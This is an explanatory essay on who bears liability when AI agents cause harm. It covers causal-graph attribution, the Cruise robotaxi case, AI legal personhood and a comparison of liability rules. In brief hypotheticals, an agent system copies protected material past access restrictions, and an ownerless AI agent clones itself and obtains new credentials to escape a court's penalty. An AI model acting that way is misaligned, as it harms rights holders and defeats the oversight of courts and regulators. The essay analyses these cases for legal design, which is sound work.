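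Mukherjee and Chang then draw a graph of causes whose nodes are individuals, organisations and AI systems. Arrows between the nodes represent contributions, such as an instruction or a design decision. Mukherjee and Chang weight each arrow as heavy, moderate or light based on the three features. An AI system can appear in the middle of the graph, but liability passes through it to a person or company.

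In their hypothetical example, a user asks "CreatorBot" for a report on market trends, and it launches other AI agents that copy protected material. The user's arrow is light if the request was innocent and heavy if the user told CreatorBot to bypass a competitor's access restrictions. The developer's arrow is heavy either way, because its safeguards were weak and it ignored warnings.

One real case involved a driverless taxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi hit her too, and its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. The taxi then tried to pull over instead of staying where it was, and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 miles an hour.

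The decisive arrow in the graph runs from Cruise to its driving software. On safeguards, Mukherjee and Chang point out that Waymo and Mobileye had documented designs for bringing a car to a safe stop. On foresight, they note that the taxi's sensors had detected the pedestrian and that Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles to correct the software. They conclude that the evidence supports claims of defective design and corporate negligence.

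The comparison with other companies' designs is good evidence, but the recall cannot show what Cruise should have foreseen, because Cruise filed it five weeks after the accident. American courts also generally refuse to treat a later safety fix as proof of earlier fault. The analysis concentrates on Cruise, although a court dividing the loss would also have to consider the driver who hit the pedestrian first. The weights would not settle that division, because a weight such as "heavy" does not specify a percentage of the loss.

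The method could still change behaviour by making causation easier to prove. If the visitor's chance of proving that missing training caused her injury rose from 50% to 80%, the clinic's expected liability would rise to 1,600, just above the cost of the training. She would still receive no compensation if everyone had been careful.

### Legal personhood for AI

In 2017, the European Parliament recommended exploring a special status for the most sophisticated robots, as "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. An injured person would then always have a defendant. According to Mukherjee and Chang, the European Commission did not adopt the idea. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, called such a status "not appropriate" and warned of moral hazard, and an expert group advising the Commission also opposed it. Experts in robotics and law protested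 in a 2018 open letter. Critics mainly feared that companies would assign their riskiest activities to an artificial person with no money.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate. A court could then hold an AI agent to its contracts without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

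One of their models is the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner allowed an enslaved person to use in business. If the business went badly, the owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund. Leibo and colleagues suggest a "digital peculium", registered capital or insurance that an AI agent must have to cover the damage it might cause. Mukherjee and Chang describe a stricter Roman rule that made an owner fully liable for a transaction he had directly ordered. A modern version should probably include this rule, so that a user who ordered a harmful act could not use the fund to limit their liability.

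With a fund of 20,000 and no other claims, the visitor would receive 20,000 and bear the other 80,000. If the developer supplied the fund, the speed limit would cost it 1,000 and save it an expected 1,200, so the limit would only just be worth installing. With a fund of 15,000, it would not be worth installing. Capping liability at the fund therefore reduces both compensation and care, unless the people behind the AI agent remain liable for the rest of the loss.

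Leibo and colleagues make a stronger case for personhood when an AI agent has no identifiable owner. An agent that earned enough to pay for its own servers could keep running after its owner died. They compare such an agent to a ship, which a court can seize and sell to pay a claim even if the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court could similarly seize an AI agent's money or stop its software. But an AI agent is much easier to copy than a ship. They recognise that it could clone itself and acquire new credentials to escape a penalty, and that regulators would have to make this artificially difficult.

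Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) presents Shruti Rajagopalan's argument that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all been legal persons, but each acted through human officeholders who could be found, questioned and replaced. An AI agent without an owner has no such human. Gervais and Nay also reject personhood in *The Phantom Agent* (2026). They would let courts treat AI-generated conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes and attribute it to existing persons, which they think would achieve the same practical result.

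That seems right for the visitor, who already has three possible defendants. Several American states have in any case banned AI personhood.

### The rules compared

The table below assumes that the parties respond only to money, that courts measure costs correctly, and that the developer and the clinic do not bargain with each other. Except in the third row, it also assumes that the visitor can prove any carelessness. The last column shows who bears the loss from an accident.

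| Rule | Who takes precautions | Chance of an accident | Who bears the 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Nobody | 10% | The visitor |
| Negligence | Developer and clinic | 2% | The visitor |
| Negligence, with proof against the clinic half the time | Developer | 4% | The clinic in one accident in four, otherwise the visitor |
| Strict liability for the developer alone | Developer | 4% | The developer |
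| Strict or vicarious liability for the clinic alone | Clinic | 8% | The clinic |
| Liability for the user alone | Nobody | 10% | The user, if he can pay |
| Herbosch's combination | Developer and clinic | 2% | The developer |
| Insurance with equal premiums | Nobody | 10% | The insurer |
| Insurance with premiums that reflect care | Developer and clinic | 2% | The insurer |
| Yao's framework | Developer and clinic | 2% | Possibly the developer if the software departed from the user's goal, otherwise the visitor |
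| Operational Agency | Developer and clinic | 2% | The visitor |
| An AI person with a fund of 20,000 | Developer | 4% | The fund pays 20,000 and the visitor bears 80,000 |

Herbosch's combination and well-priced insurance do best on these numbers because they pay the visitor and leave both companies with a reason to take care. The two proposals would also work well together, since insurance would protect the visitor if the developer went bankrupt.

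The better rule depends on the numbers. The man's precaution is expensive, but the shopper could have taken a few seconds to tell her AI agent to buy no more than two cartridges. Leaving her with part of the loss would give her a reason to set that limit next time, provided the software allowed it and obeyed it. The radiologist's main precaution is to spend longer on each scan, but making her pay will not give her the time if the hospital decides how many scans she must read in a day.
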